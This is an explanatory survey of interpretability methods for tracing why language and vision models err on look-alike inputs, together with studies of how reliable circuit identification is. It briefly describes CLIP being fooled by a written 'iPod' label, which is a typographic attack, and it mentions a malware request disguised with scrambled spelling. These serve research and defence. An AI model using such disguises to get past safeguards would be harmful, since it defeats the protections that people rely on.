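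Rewording a problem may not fully remove the resemblance, either. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) did the reverse, disguising classic probability paradoxes while keeping their mathematics. Accuracy fell by more than 20% on average, but some of the stronger models still recognised the original problem. When one problem was altered so that the right answer was not to switch, several models still gave the classic answer, "switch".

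The evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps is mixed. On the unpuzzles, reasoning models generally did better than the others, but on RoR-Bench Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% with extended reasoning and 27% without it. Reasoning can also lead a model to reject a correct reading. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of Fibonacci's rabbit problem in which the first pair is permanently infertile. A model without extended reasoning correctly concluded that the population would stay constant. A reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

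The 2026 riddle scores come from models running without extended reasoning, so they may understate what the same models can do with it. They still show that the problem persisted among leading models and varied greatly between them. On SimpleBench, a related set of trick questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% in late 2025, compared with 83.7% for a group of nine people.

Similar failures occur outside famous puzzles. *MedEinst* (2026) tested models on medical cases with subtle evidence against the diagnosis that first seems likely. Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at ordinary diagnosis than less capable models, but these cases misled it more often, at a rate of 60.9%. Across the models tested, size had no meaningful relation to resistance to being misled.

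### The car-wash question

Some look-alike inputs resemble a common type of question rather than one famous text. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), researchers asked models whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there to be washed. The paper gives examples of Gemini and DeepSeek recommending a walk. Its questions were chosen to provoke failures, so they cannot show how common such failures are.

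*The Model Says Walk* (2026) studied the question more closely in seven models. It measured each model's preference as

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

where p is the probability of each answer. With the car wash 100 metres away, six models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question, with average scores from 2.2 to 13.8. A score of 2.2 makes "walk" about nine times as probable as "drive". GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the exception and preferred driving every time.

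The researchers then varied the distance and compared the results with those for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is a sensible choice. In every model, the preference for walking changed with distance in the same way for both trips. Mentioning the car wash lowered that preference by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model, when it should have made distance irrelevant. Hiding the distance moved all seven models towards driving. The purpose of the trip therefore affected the answer, but in most models it did not outweigh the distance.

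### The apple labelled "iPod"

In the best-known image test, from 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple and showed it to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The team had also found neurons in CLIP that responded both to a thing and to its written name. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) summarises the team's proposed explanation for the error as neurons that respond to the same concept in different formats. On that account, the label would activate an "iPod" neuron much as a picture of an iPod would.

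*Reading Isn't Believing* (2021) repeated the test with an apple labelled "bee". In one case, CLIP classified the apple as a bee with more than 98% confidence. Misspelled labels did not have the same effect. The weakness also occurs in other models and outside staged examples. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text in the image lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

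Later work looked for the parts of CLIP that read text. *Dyslexify* (2025) added misleading words to ordinary photographs and trained simple classifiers to recover the words from CLIP's activations. At the final layer, these classifiers identified the written label with more than 99% accuracy in every model tested. *Not What You Asked For* reports that researchers have traced the effect to particular attention heads in the later layers, which copy information about text to the position that CLIP uses for its final comparison. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) offers a way to find and suppress such heads without labelled examples.

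These findings make the labelled apple look more like a wrong-circuit error than the original explanation did. If one neuron represents iPods in any format, the same component handles both reading and object recognition, so there is no separate circuit that could have caused the error. Heads that specialise in text are more plausible as components that serve another task. But captions often repeat words that appear in a picture, so reading those words is also part of CLIP's ordinary task. Its answer might therefore count as a shortcut instead, and the apple's classification would be the same either way.

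### Four explanations for one answer

Wrong answers to altered puzzles are just as ambiguous. If a model answers 2.3 hours when asked when the two cars driving apart will meet, components for ordinary problems, where the cars do meet, may have overridden the right ones, or the right ones may have been too weak. The right circuit may also have received "towards" as input instead of "apart", or the model may have no component that checks whether the cars can meet.

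Behavioural tests can make some of these explanations less likely. If a model solves the same problem in a new setting, it probably has a suitable circuit, although the one it uses there might be different and unable to handle the original wording. The model's written reasoning may show which method it followed, as it did with the chameleons, but the model could have followed that method because the right components were too weak or because an earlier component represented the problem incorrectly. The cause is also hard to identify when a prompt's examples fit two tasks.

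Even a precise measurement of the output can't easily show whether a model used the wrong circuit or activated the right one too weakly, because the output depends on the difference between competing contributions. In the car-wash test, logits of 5.2 for "walk" and 3 for "drive" give a score of 2.2, and so do logits of 3.2 and 1, so the relative probabilities of the two answers are the same in both cases. If the model normally gave "drive" a logit of 3, the first pair would suggest an unusually strong push towards walking and the second an unusually weak push towards driving. Hiding the distance doesn't show which of these happened either, because it changes the input to every component at once.

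## How researchers identify the circuit a network used

To find out which components pushed a model towards recommending walking to the car wash, researchers can keep the prompt fixed and change or measure one part of the network at a time. They developed most of their methods to explain how a network performs a whole task, and often average the results over many prompts. A look-alike error happens on one input, where the network may behave differently from the average, so researchers need to know whether a method also works on a single prompt.

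### Activation patching and ablation

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains patching with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on a similar prompt, "The Louvre is in", and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component's activation with the saved value, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each component shows which ones carry information about the landmark.

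The second prompt determines what the test can find. If it were the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", patching would locate the components that track the prompt's language instead. Components that behave the same way on both prompts have no effect when patched. For example, comparing a prompt about Angela Merkel's country with one about Joe Biden's would not reveal components that only detect that the answer is a country. For a look-alike error, a good second prompt would contain the same question without the misleading cue.

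Suppose networking vocabulary leads a model to answer "bandwidth" instead of "mesh" in the fishing-net example, but the model answers correctly when the sentence uses plainer words. The logits in this table are invented. They are relative to the average logit across the vocabulary, because adding the same amount to every logit would not change the probabilities.

| Run | "mesh" | "bandwidth" | Difference |
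|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Look-alike wording | 3.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| Look-alike wording, one head patched from the plain run | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Look-alike wording, same head set to its average | 3.1 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

The share of the gap that the patch restores is

(patched − failed) / (correct − failed) = (1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 50%

The patch also changes the answer to "mesh". Most of the improvement comes from the fall in the logit for "bandwidth", so the head had mainly been promoting the wrong word. The last row is a mean ablation, which replaces the head's activation with its average over many texts. This also corrects the answer, so the correction does not require the head's value from the successful run. That result favours a wrong circuit over weak activation or a wrong state in this head. If the ablation had instead lowered the logit for "mesh", the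 head would have been helping, and the patch would have worked by giving it a stronger or more accurate signal. A wrong-circuit claim would still need evidence that the effect is specific and a comparison with random heads.

Denoising copies activations from a successful run into a failed one to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the right answer. Noising copies them the other way to test whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two methods can identify different components. If the right answer requires two heads to work together, noising finds them because disrupting either one breaks the answer, but denoising misses them because restoring only one does nothing. The reverse happens when either head is enough on its own. An error on a look-alike input could involve two heads that each promote the wrong word strongly enough to decide the answer,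 and restoring them one at a time would then miss both.

Backup components cause a similar problem. When researchers ablate a name mover head in GPT-2 small, another head starts copying the name. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups make up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablated head can look much less important than it was.

Zero ablation needs no second prompt or average, but zero may be a value that the component never normally takes. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, treats noising as the default and suggests zero ablation when there is no contrasting pair.

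Path patching sends a change to only one later component, whereas ordinary patching lets it affect all of them. This can show whether two components interact directly. In the fishing example, it could show whether a networking head promotes "bandwidth" directly or suppresses a head that would have promoted "mesh". In the second case, the right circuit would be weak because the wrong one was suppressing it.

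Patching uses a single pair of prompts, and the result may not hold for others. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow differences between prompts when looking for a circuit and a wide variety of prompts when confirming it.

### Gradient-based approximations and automatic search

Patching every attention head in CodeLlama-7b separately would take 1,024 runs for one pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give the formula as

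estimated effect = (∂m/∂a) × (a′ − a)

Here m is the quantity of interest, such as a logit difference. A component's activation is a in the run under study and a′ in the other run. The gradient ∂m/∂a measures how much m changes for a tiny change in a. The method needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for all components.

Attribution patching can give a wrong estimate when the effect is not proportional to the change in activation. Suppose m = 2 × ReLU(a − 1), with a = 0.8 in the failed run and 2 in the successful one. Patching raises m from 0 to 2, but the gradient at 0.8 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. With the ten points that Marks and colleagues use, the estimate is 2.16. They found that attribution patching was usually accurate for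 their features but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients. Researchers can use estimates from either method to choose candidates, then patch those candidates to measure their actual effects.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for a circuit's connections. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and works backwards. At each component, it replaces the signal from one earlier component with the signal from a contrasting prompt and measures how much this changes the model's predicted probabilities. If the extra change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently. The remaining connections form the circuit.

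In one test of ACDC, GPT-2 small completed prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections, and researchers had previously found all 68 by hand. It was less reliable on two tiny transformers that implement known algorithms. It recovered their circuits perfectly when it replaced signals with zeros, but performed poorly when it replaced them with signals from contrasting inputs.

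ACDC averages its measurements over a set of prompts, so it describes how a network performs a task overall and could easily miss an unusual error. If one prompt in 100 is a look-alike, a connection that changes the score by 1 on only that prompt shifts the average by 0.01. A researcher could instead run ACDC on many look-alike prompts on which the network fails in the same way, then compare the result with the circuit for prompts on which it succeeds.

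### Describing components in words

Patching can show that a component matters without showing what it contributes. Researchers can study its contribution by projecting its output onto the vocabulary. A model computes each token's logit by multiplying a fixed vector for that token with the final vector for the text, after some rescaling. Because components' contributions add up, a researcher can apply the same calculation to one head's output and list the tokens it promotes most. This can reveal heads like those Yang and colleagues found, whose output translates into words such as "opposite".

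A head's output depends on the text, so its list describes only one input. A neuron always adds the same vector at varying strength, so its list stays the same. Both lists cover only the direct effect on the network's output, so they may show little about an early component that works mainly through later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, found that these lists were usually more meaningful for features in later layers.

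Researchers can use language models to describe what activates a neuron. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Arora and colleagues used descriptions from earlier work at the research organisation Transluce. A language model had written 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron, and a second model had tried to predict the neuron's activations from each one. The description that gave the best predictions became the neuron's label.

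These labels summarise behaviour over a large body of text and may not fit a particular input. A neuron labelled "Bible verses" could be doing something more general when a model compares two decimals. People also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature in an addition circuit represented sums ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

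### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Since a head or neuron may have more than one role, some researchers split activations into narrower features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation vector x as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each feature has a fixed direction vᵢ and a strength fᵢ(x) that depends on the input. The vector b is constant, and ε(x) is the part of x the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training penalises large errors and large numbers of active features. For Pythia-70M, a small open language model, Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as activation dimensions.

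An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but it does not simplify the computation that produced them. A feature usually combines many neurons, each responding nonlinearly to its inputs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda therefore explored transcoders, which approximate a whole feed-forward block. A transcoder takes the block's input and predicts its output using a wider layer in which few units are active at a time. This makes it easier to calculate how much one feature contributes to another.

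Training either kind of network requires a large body of text. Once trained, it can analyse a single prompt.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows which features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues start with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. They then replace the original neurons with these features to get a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts that excluded the easiest predictions, so it was not accurate enough to explain individual answers.

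The researchers therefore adjust the replacement model for each prompt. They add error terms equal to whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and they copy the original model's attention patterns. The adjusted model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. In the adjusted model, a feature with activation a and a connection of weight w to a later feature contributes a × w to the later feature's input, and these contributions are added together. Error terms have no incoming connections, so researchers cannot trace a path back beyond them.

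Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so the researchers remove the parts that influence the output least. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then group related features by hand.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contains a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". It also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

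A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the path by changing features in the original model. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features that promote capital names, it gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

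The Sacramento answer is an example of a wrong state because the circuit for finding capitals still worked but received the wrong information. Ameisen and colleagues produced a similar error in arithmetic by suppressing the features for the final 6 in 36 + 59, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed correct because other features represented the sum's approximate size.

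When a model fails on a look-alike prompt, a graph could show a path from the misleading cue to the wrong answer. Weak activation of the right circuit is harder to find because a graph normally includes only active features. If the right circuit was inactive, the researcher would have to identify its features from a similar prompt on which the model succeeded.

The graphs also did not originally explain attention patterns. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed information about option B reaching the output but not how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. Unusual text can also leave most of a graph unexplained. In the graph for a malware request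 disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their attribution graphs provided satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from those successes. A graph that shows no wrong circuit is therefore weak evidence that the network did not use one.

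Training the transcoder is the main initial work, but researchers can then reuse it on any number of prompts. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* produces graphs for models that already have transcoders, and users can test the graphs by changing features. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have also replicated and extended the method, and they describe their work on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

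### Tracing neurons directly

Arora and colleagues' method needs no additional network. They found that neuron circuits can be as sparse as feature circuits, whereas earlier comparisons had found feature circuits to be sparser. For example, Marks and colleagues studied how models choose between singular and plural verbs. In Pythia-70M, 100 features accounted for most of the performance, while around 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 500 features and 50,000 neurons.

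Two changes removed the difference. Earlier studies had measured the output of the feed-forward block, where the contributions of all its neurons are mixed. Arora and colleagues measured each neuron's activation before that step, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which runs the model normally but computes gradients as though each nonlinear step were a fixed multiplication for that input. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten in their version of integrated gradients.

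The researchers judged the circuits by their faithfulness, which measures how well a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour without the rest of the network:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

In this case, m is the average difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms. The full model's score is m(M), m(C) is the score when every component outside the circuit is fixed at its average, and m(∅) is the score when all components are fixed this way. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. If m(M), m(C) and m(∅) were 4, 3 and 0, faithfulness would be 0.75. About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for almost perfect faithfulness. Because faithfulness is based on averages, a circuit can score well and still fail to explain particular inputs.

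The method can also trace a single prompt by comparing each neuron's activation with zero, which makes it useful for look-alike errors that have no obvious contrasting prompt. Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas question in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found 257 influential neurons. They chose 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening the neurons in a group changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting one neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

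Using neurons avoids the reconstruction errors of autoencoders and transcoders, but a circuit with hundreds of neurons is still hard to understand. The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and excluded 12 others from all their circuits.

### Finding and removing a misleading cue

Marks and colleagues used feature circuits to correct a classifier that had learned to rely on gender. They trained the classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so it could succeed in training by recognising gender alone. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

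In Pythia-70M, the circuit behind the classifier's decisions had 67 features. The researchers inspected the text that activated each feature and the words it promoted, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. In Gemma-2-2B, they judged 43 of 46 irrelevant. They set these features to zero and, in a further test, retrained the final classification step on the original biographies. The table shows the percentage of professions identified correctly. The "worst group" is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession had the lowest accuracy.

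| Classifier | Pythia, overall | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, overall | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 18.0 |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| Irrelevant features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 93.1 |

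In Pythia, the classifier's answers originally matched a person's gender 87.4% of the time. After the researchers removed the features they had chosen, this fell to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Removing random features instead changed almost nothing, so the improvement depended on which features they chose. The smaller initial gain in Gemma suggests that some of the removed features also carried useful information.

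The classifier used gender as a shortcut because it gave the right answer for every training biography. The gender features it used already had an ordinary use in the original language model, where some of them promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. The classifier used them for a different purpose, which makes the case similar to a wrong-circuit error. But the circuits were averaged over a dataset, so they do not show which features caused any one mistake.

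In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS 2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues found misleading cues by tracing individual images through vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as language models process tokens. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from the vectors that pass between layers, and averaged each feature over all the patches. They then selected the features that most influenced the image's classification and worked backwards through the layers, using gradients to estimate the importance of connections. Tracing one image took a few seconds.

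Photographs of freight cars in ImageNet, a standard image collection, often include graffiti. In the circuit for one such photograph, features for graffiti, containers and wheels fed into a later "freight car" feature. The researchers examined seven classes for which earlier work had identified misleading cues, and found the cue in the circuit each time. They then removed one cue feature per class and tested whether the model could tell images of the real object from images that contained only the cue. The average score on this test rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A method that analyses all the training images in each class scored 0.917.

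A feature identified from one image therefore helped on many others. It is less clear whether removing it harmed ordinary classification. Overall accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%, but because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, accuracy could still have fallen by about 14 percentage points in each of the seven classes.

### Comparing the methods

The methods are most useful together. A fast method can suggest which components caused an error, patching or ablation can test whether they did, and descriptions or tests on other tasks can help show what those components normally do. The last column of the table leaves out the possibility that the network lacks the right circuit. Any intervention that reliably corrects the answer would be evidence against that possibility.

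| Method | What it needs | What it reveals | Cost | Explanations it can help tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | A contrasting prompt | Components that carry the difference between two prompts; works on one input | One run per component | Separates faults in the right circuit from a wrong circuit when combined with ablation |
| Ablation | The failed prompt, plus other text for averages | Components on which an answer depends; works on one input | One run per component | Supports a wrong circuit if removing components of another task corrects the answer |
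| Attribution patching and integrated gradients | Gradients and a contrasting prompt or zero baseline | Estimated effects of many components; works on one input or a dataset | Low; integrated gradients needs more backward passes | Same as patching or ablation, once those methods confirm the estimates |
| ACDC | A set of prompts and contrasting prompts | The connections used for a task; describes a dataset | Up to one test per connection | None alone; comparing failed and successful prompts may suggest a wrong circuit |
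| Projection onto the vocabulary | The component's output | Tokens that the component directly promotes; works on one input | Very low | None alone |
| Automatic neuron descriptions | A large body of text and language models | What usually activates a neuron; describes a dataset | High at first, then reusable | None alone; can suggest that a neuron serves another task |
| Sparse feature circuits | Trained autoencoders | Features behind a decision; works on one input or a dataset | High for training, then low | Can support a wrong circuit or reveal a shortcut when combined with ablation |
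| Attribution graphs | A trained transcoder | Paths from the prompt to the output; works on one input | High for training; interpretation is slow | Can suggest a wrong circuit or wrong state; weak activation requires a successful prompt for comparison |
| Neuron tracing with RelP | Gradients; a contrasting prompt is optional | Influential neurons and their connections; works on one input or a dataset | One backward pass to score neurons, more for connections | Same as attribution graphs, with interventions to confirm |

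## How reliable circuit identification is when inputs vary

A circuit-finding method will usually return different components for a look-alike prompt than for an ordinary one. This difference doesn't by itself show that the network used different circuits, because the method might return different components when run twice on similar inputs, and several sets of components might be able to do the same job. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much such differences mean.

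### Circuits from different versions of a task

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* questions the usual practice of averaging over a dataset to obtain one circuit per task. The study covers the name-copying task, addition, continuing repeated sequences, and "entity binding", in which a prompt lists the contents of several boxes and the model must say what is in one of them. The researchers wrote 32 variants that kept the task but changed its complexity, grammar or subject matter. For each variant, they used integrated gradients to estimate the importance of every connection and kept the top 5%.

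They then tested each circuit on other variants of its task. They counted a circuit as failing if its faithfulness was lower than that of the variant's own circuit by more than random variation in the test prompts could explain. In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, both circuits worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. One of the larger failures was in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

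The 86 one-way results are ambiguous evidence of separate mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but a circuit for sums of two did not work on sums of three. The longer sums may need everything the shorter ones do, plus something more. The 7 pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence.

The study also found that one circuit can contain two mechanisms. In Llama, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, where a negative score means it did worse than a model with every component ablated. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. When the researchers mixed the two datasets, they got a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. About 98% of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. So if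 a model used another task's circuit on some prompts in a dataset, averaging could make that circuit part of "the circuit for the task", and researchers would not be able to tell from a high faithfulness score.

As a remedy, the researchers suggest grouping prompts by which connections matter for them before looking for circuits. This largely separated the variants in all 7 pairs that failed in both directions. For the other pairs, it did not consistently produce more distinct circuits than random grouping did. The researchers leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group, which someone investigating a single look-alike error would need to do.

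### Circuits that differ but behave alike

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and changed only how common its words were in the training data. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five again. The model had to produce the target. The researchers sorted the words into four frequency bands, added a control condition that mixed the bands, and ran ACDC on three separate samples from each condition. They did this for five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

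Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.366, which means two circuits of equal size would share about 54% of their connections. Circuits from different samples of the same band had an overlap of only 0.385. Most of the variation therefore had nothing to do with word frequency, and the low overlap between bands is not good evidence of separate mechanisms.

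The researchers then tested whether the remaining difference affected performance. They started with the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 0.756 on the condition they came from and by 0.733 on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by 0.010. Across the five models, the gain on other conditions was 81–97% of the gain on the original one. The researchers also swapped activations between bands, which changed the answer as expected at least 94% of the time in the four larger models.

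The small advantage on the original condition is harder to interpret. It disappeared when the researchers set the removed signals to zero, but doing so also reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, where an advantage would be hard to detect.

To check that their methods could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the right answer was a word copied from the prompt or an entry in a memorised table. In six models, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating the feed-forward blocks did the reverse. The circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated runs on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

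### Whether the two studies conflict

| | *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Complexity, grammar or subject matter | Word frequency |
| Models | GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Five Pythia models |
| Method | Integrated gradients | ACDC, on three samples per condition |
| Test of transfer | Faithfulness on another variant | Accuracy on another frequency band |
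| Main result | Circuits worked in both directions in 43 of 136 pairs | Connections specific to one condition helped the others almost as much |

The studies agree where their tasks are most alike. All nine pairs of circuits for continuing a repeated sequence worked in both directions, and that task is much the same as Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying test. The failures in both directions occurred in the name-copying and entity-binding tasks, where a variant can change what the model has to track. Replacing common words with rare ones, by contrast, does not change the required computation.

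Both studies also suggest that overlap is a poor guide to function. In the first, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that worked in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that failed in both.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found a one-way pattern. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits found on common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. They attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. Size can't explain the 86 one-way pairs in the other study, which compared circuits with the same number of connections. Chance differences between searches might explain some of those pairs, because that study set its margin for random variation by resampling test prompts rather than repeating the search for circuits.

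Researchers still disagree somewhat about how often one task involves several mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied only word frequency, in copying and in a smaller test on subject–verb agreement. They did not test whether the model processes rare words differently at particular positions in the text or through different features within a component.

To conclude that two inputs used different circuits, a researcher should therefore show that each circuit fails on the other input, and that the failure recurs when they repeat the search on new samples. A difference between the two lists of components is not enough. The two-rule experiment provides even stronger evidence, because ablating one set of components damaged only the first behaviour and ablating another damaged only the second.

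### Many circuits for one function

A small network can contain many circuits for the same function. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible part of the network on its own and found that 85 of them computed XOR perfectly.

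The researchers also looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations consistent with its activations, for a total of 45,543. The researchers also started from just two algorithms for XOR and searched for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 places that passed every intervention test perfectly.

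When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they searched only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. These counts can't be extrapolated to language models, whose components have far more to do than those of an XOR network, but the problem occurs in language models too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two circuits that both perform the name-copying task perfectly but overlap by only 4.1%.

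When a network gives a wrong answer on a similar-looking input, a circuit that reproduces that answer when run alone may not have caused the error, so researchers also need to ablate the circuit in the full network.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed tests for how well a circuit accounts for a behaviour. Three of them are strict:

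- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of the rest of the model should be unrelated to that of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection added at random.

Shi and colleagues applied these tests to two circuits that programmers had built into transformers and four that researchers had found in trained ones. The built-in circuits passed all three tests. Among the others, a circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing code documentation passed only minimality. The name-copying and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small passed none. They could remove about 20% of the connections in the name-copying circuit and 50% in the greater-than circuit with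 little loss of faithfulness. The greater-than circuit is a standard benchmark for automatic methods such as ACDC, so a method that recovers it completely may be recovering connections that the task doesn't need.

These circuits were still far better than chance. Shi and colleagues tested whether each one was more faithful than at least 96 of 100 random circuits. The name-copying and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections.

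Tests that removed the circuits were less reliable. When the researchers replaced the removed signals with signals from contrasting prompts, removing the name-copying or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation, which replaces the signals with zeros. The damage from an ablation can therefore depend heavily on the replacement values, so any comparison with random components should use the same values.

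### Corrections through unused pathways

An intervention can also correct an answer by a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed how this happens when researchers patch a single direction within a component's activations. If a is the activation in the current run, a′ is the activation in the other run and v is a direction of length one, the patch produces

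a + (v·a′ − v·a)v

Their toy network copies its input x to the output through three hidden units with the values x, 0 and x. The output weights on these units are 0, 2 and 1, so the output equals x. Suppose a researcher wants the network to treat an input of 1 as though it were 5.

1. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5.
2. The researcher patches along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units.
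3. The patch adds (2, 2, 0), so the hidden values become (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0×3 + 2×2 + 1×1 = 5.

The patch misleadingly makes this direction appear to carry the input to the output. The third unit carries the signal, and it keeps its original value of 1. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero on ordinary inputs. The patch changes the output because the first unit differs between the two inputs and the chosen direction transfers that difference to the second unit. Patching either of these two units alone leaves the output at 1.

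Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small with distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as intended. They looked for a direction that represents which name comes first in the name-copying task. Patching one such direction in a feed-forward block reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. The reduction was only 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that later layers cannot respond to, and patching the whole block slightly increased the preference. A similar removal had much less effect on a direction in the vector that passes between layers. Patching that direction switched the model's preference to the other name on 74.8% of prompts, and on 63.1% after they removed the part that the name mover heads cannot respond to.

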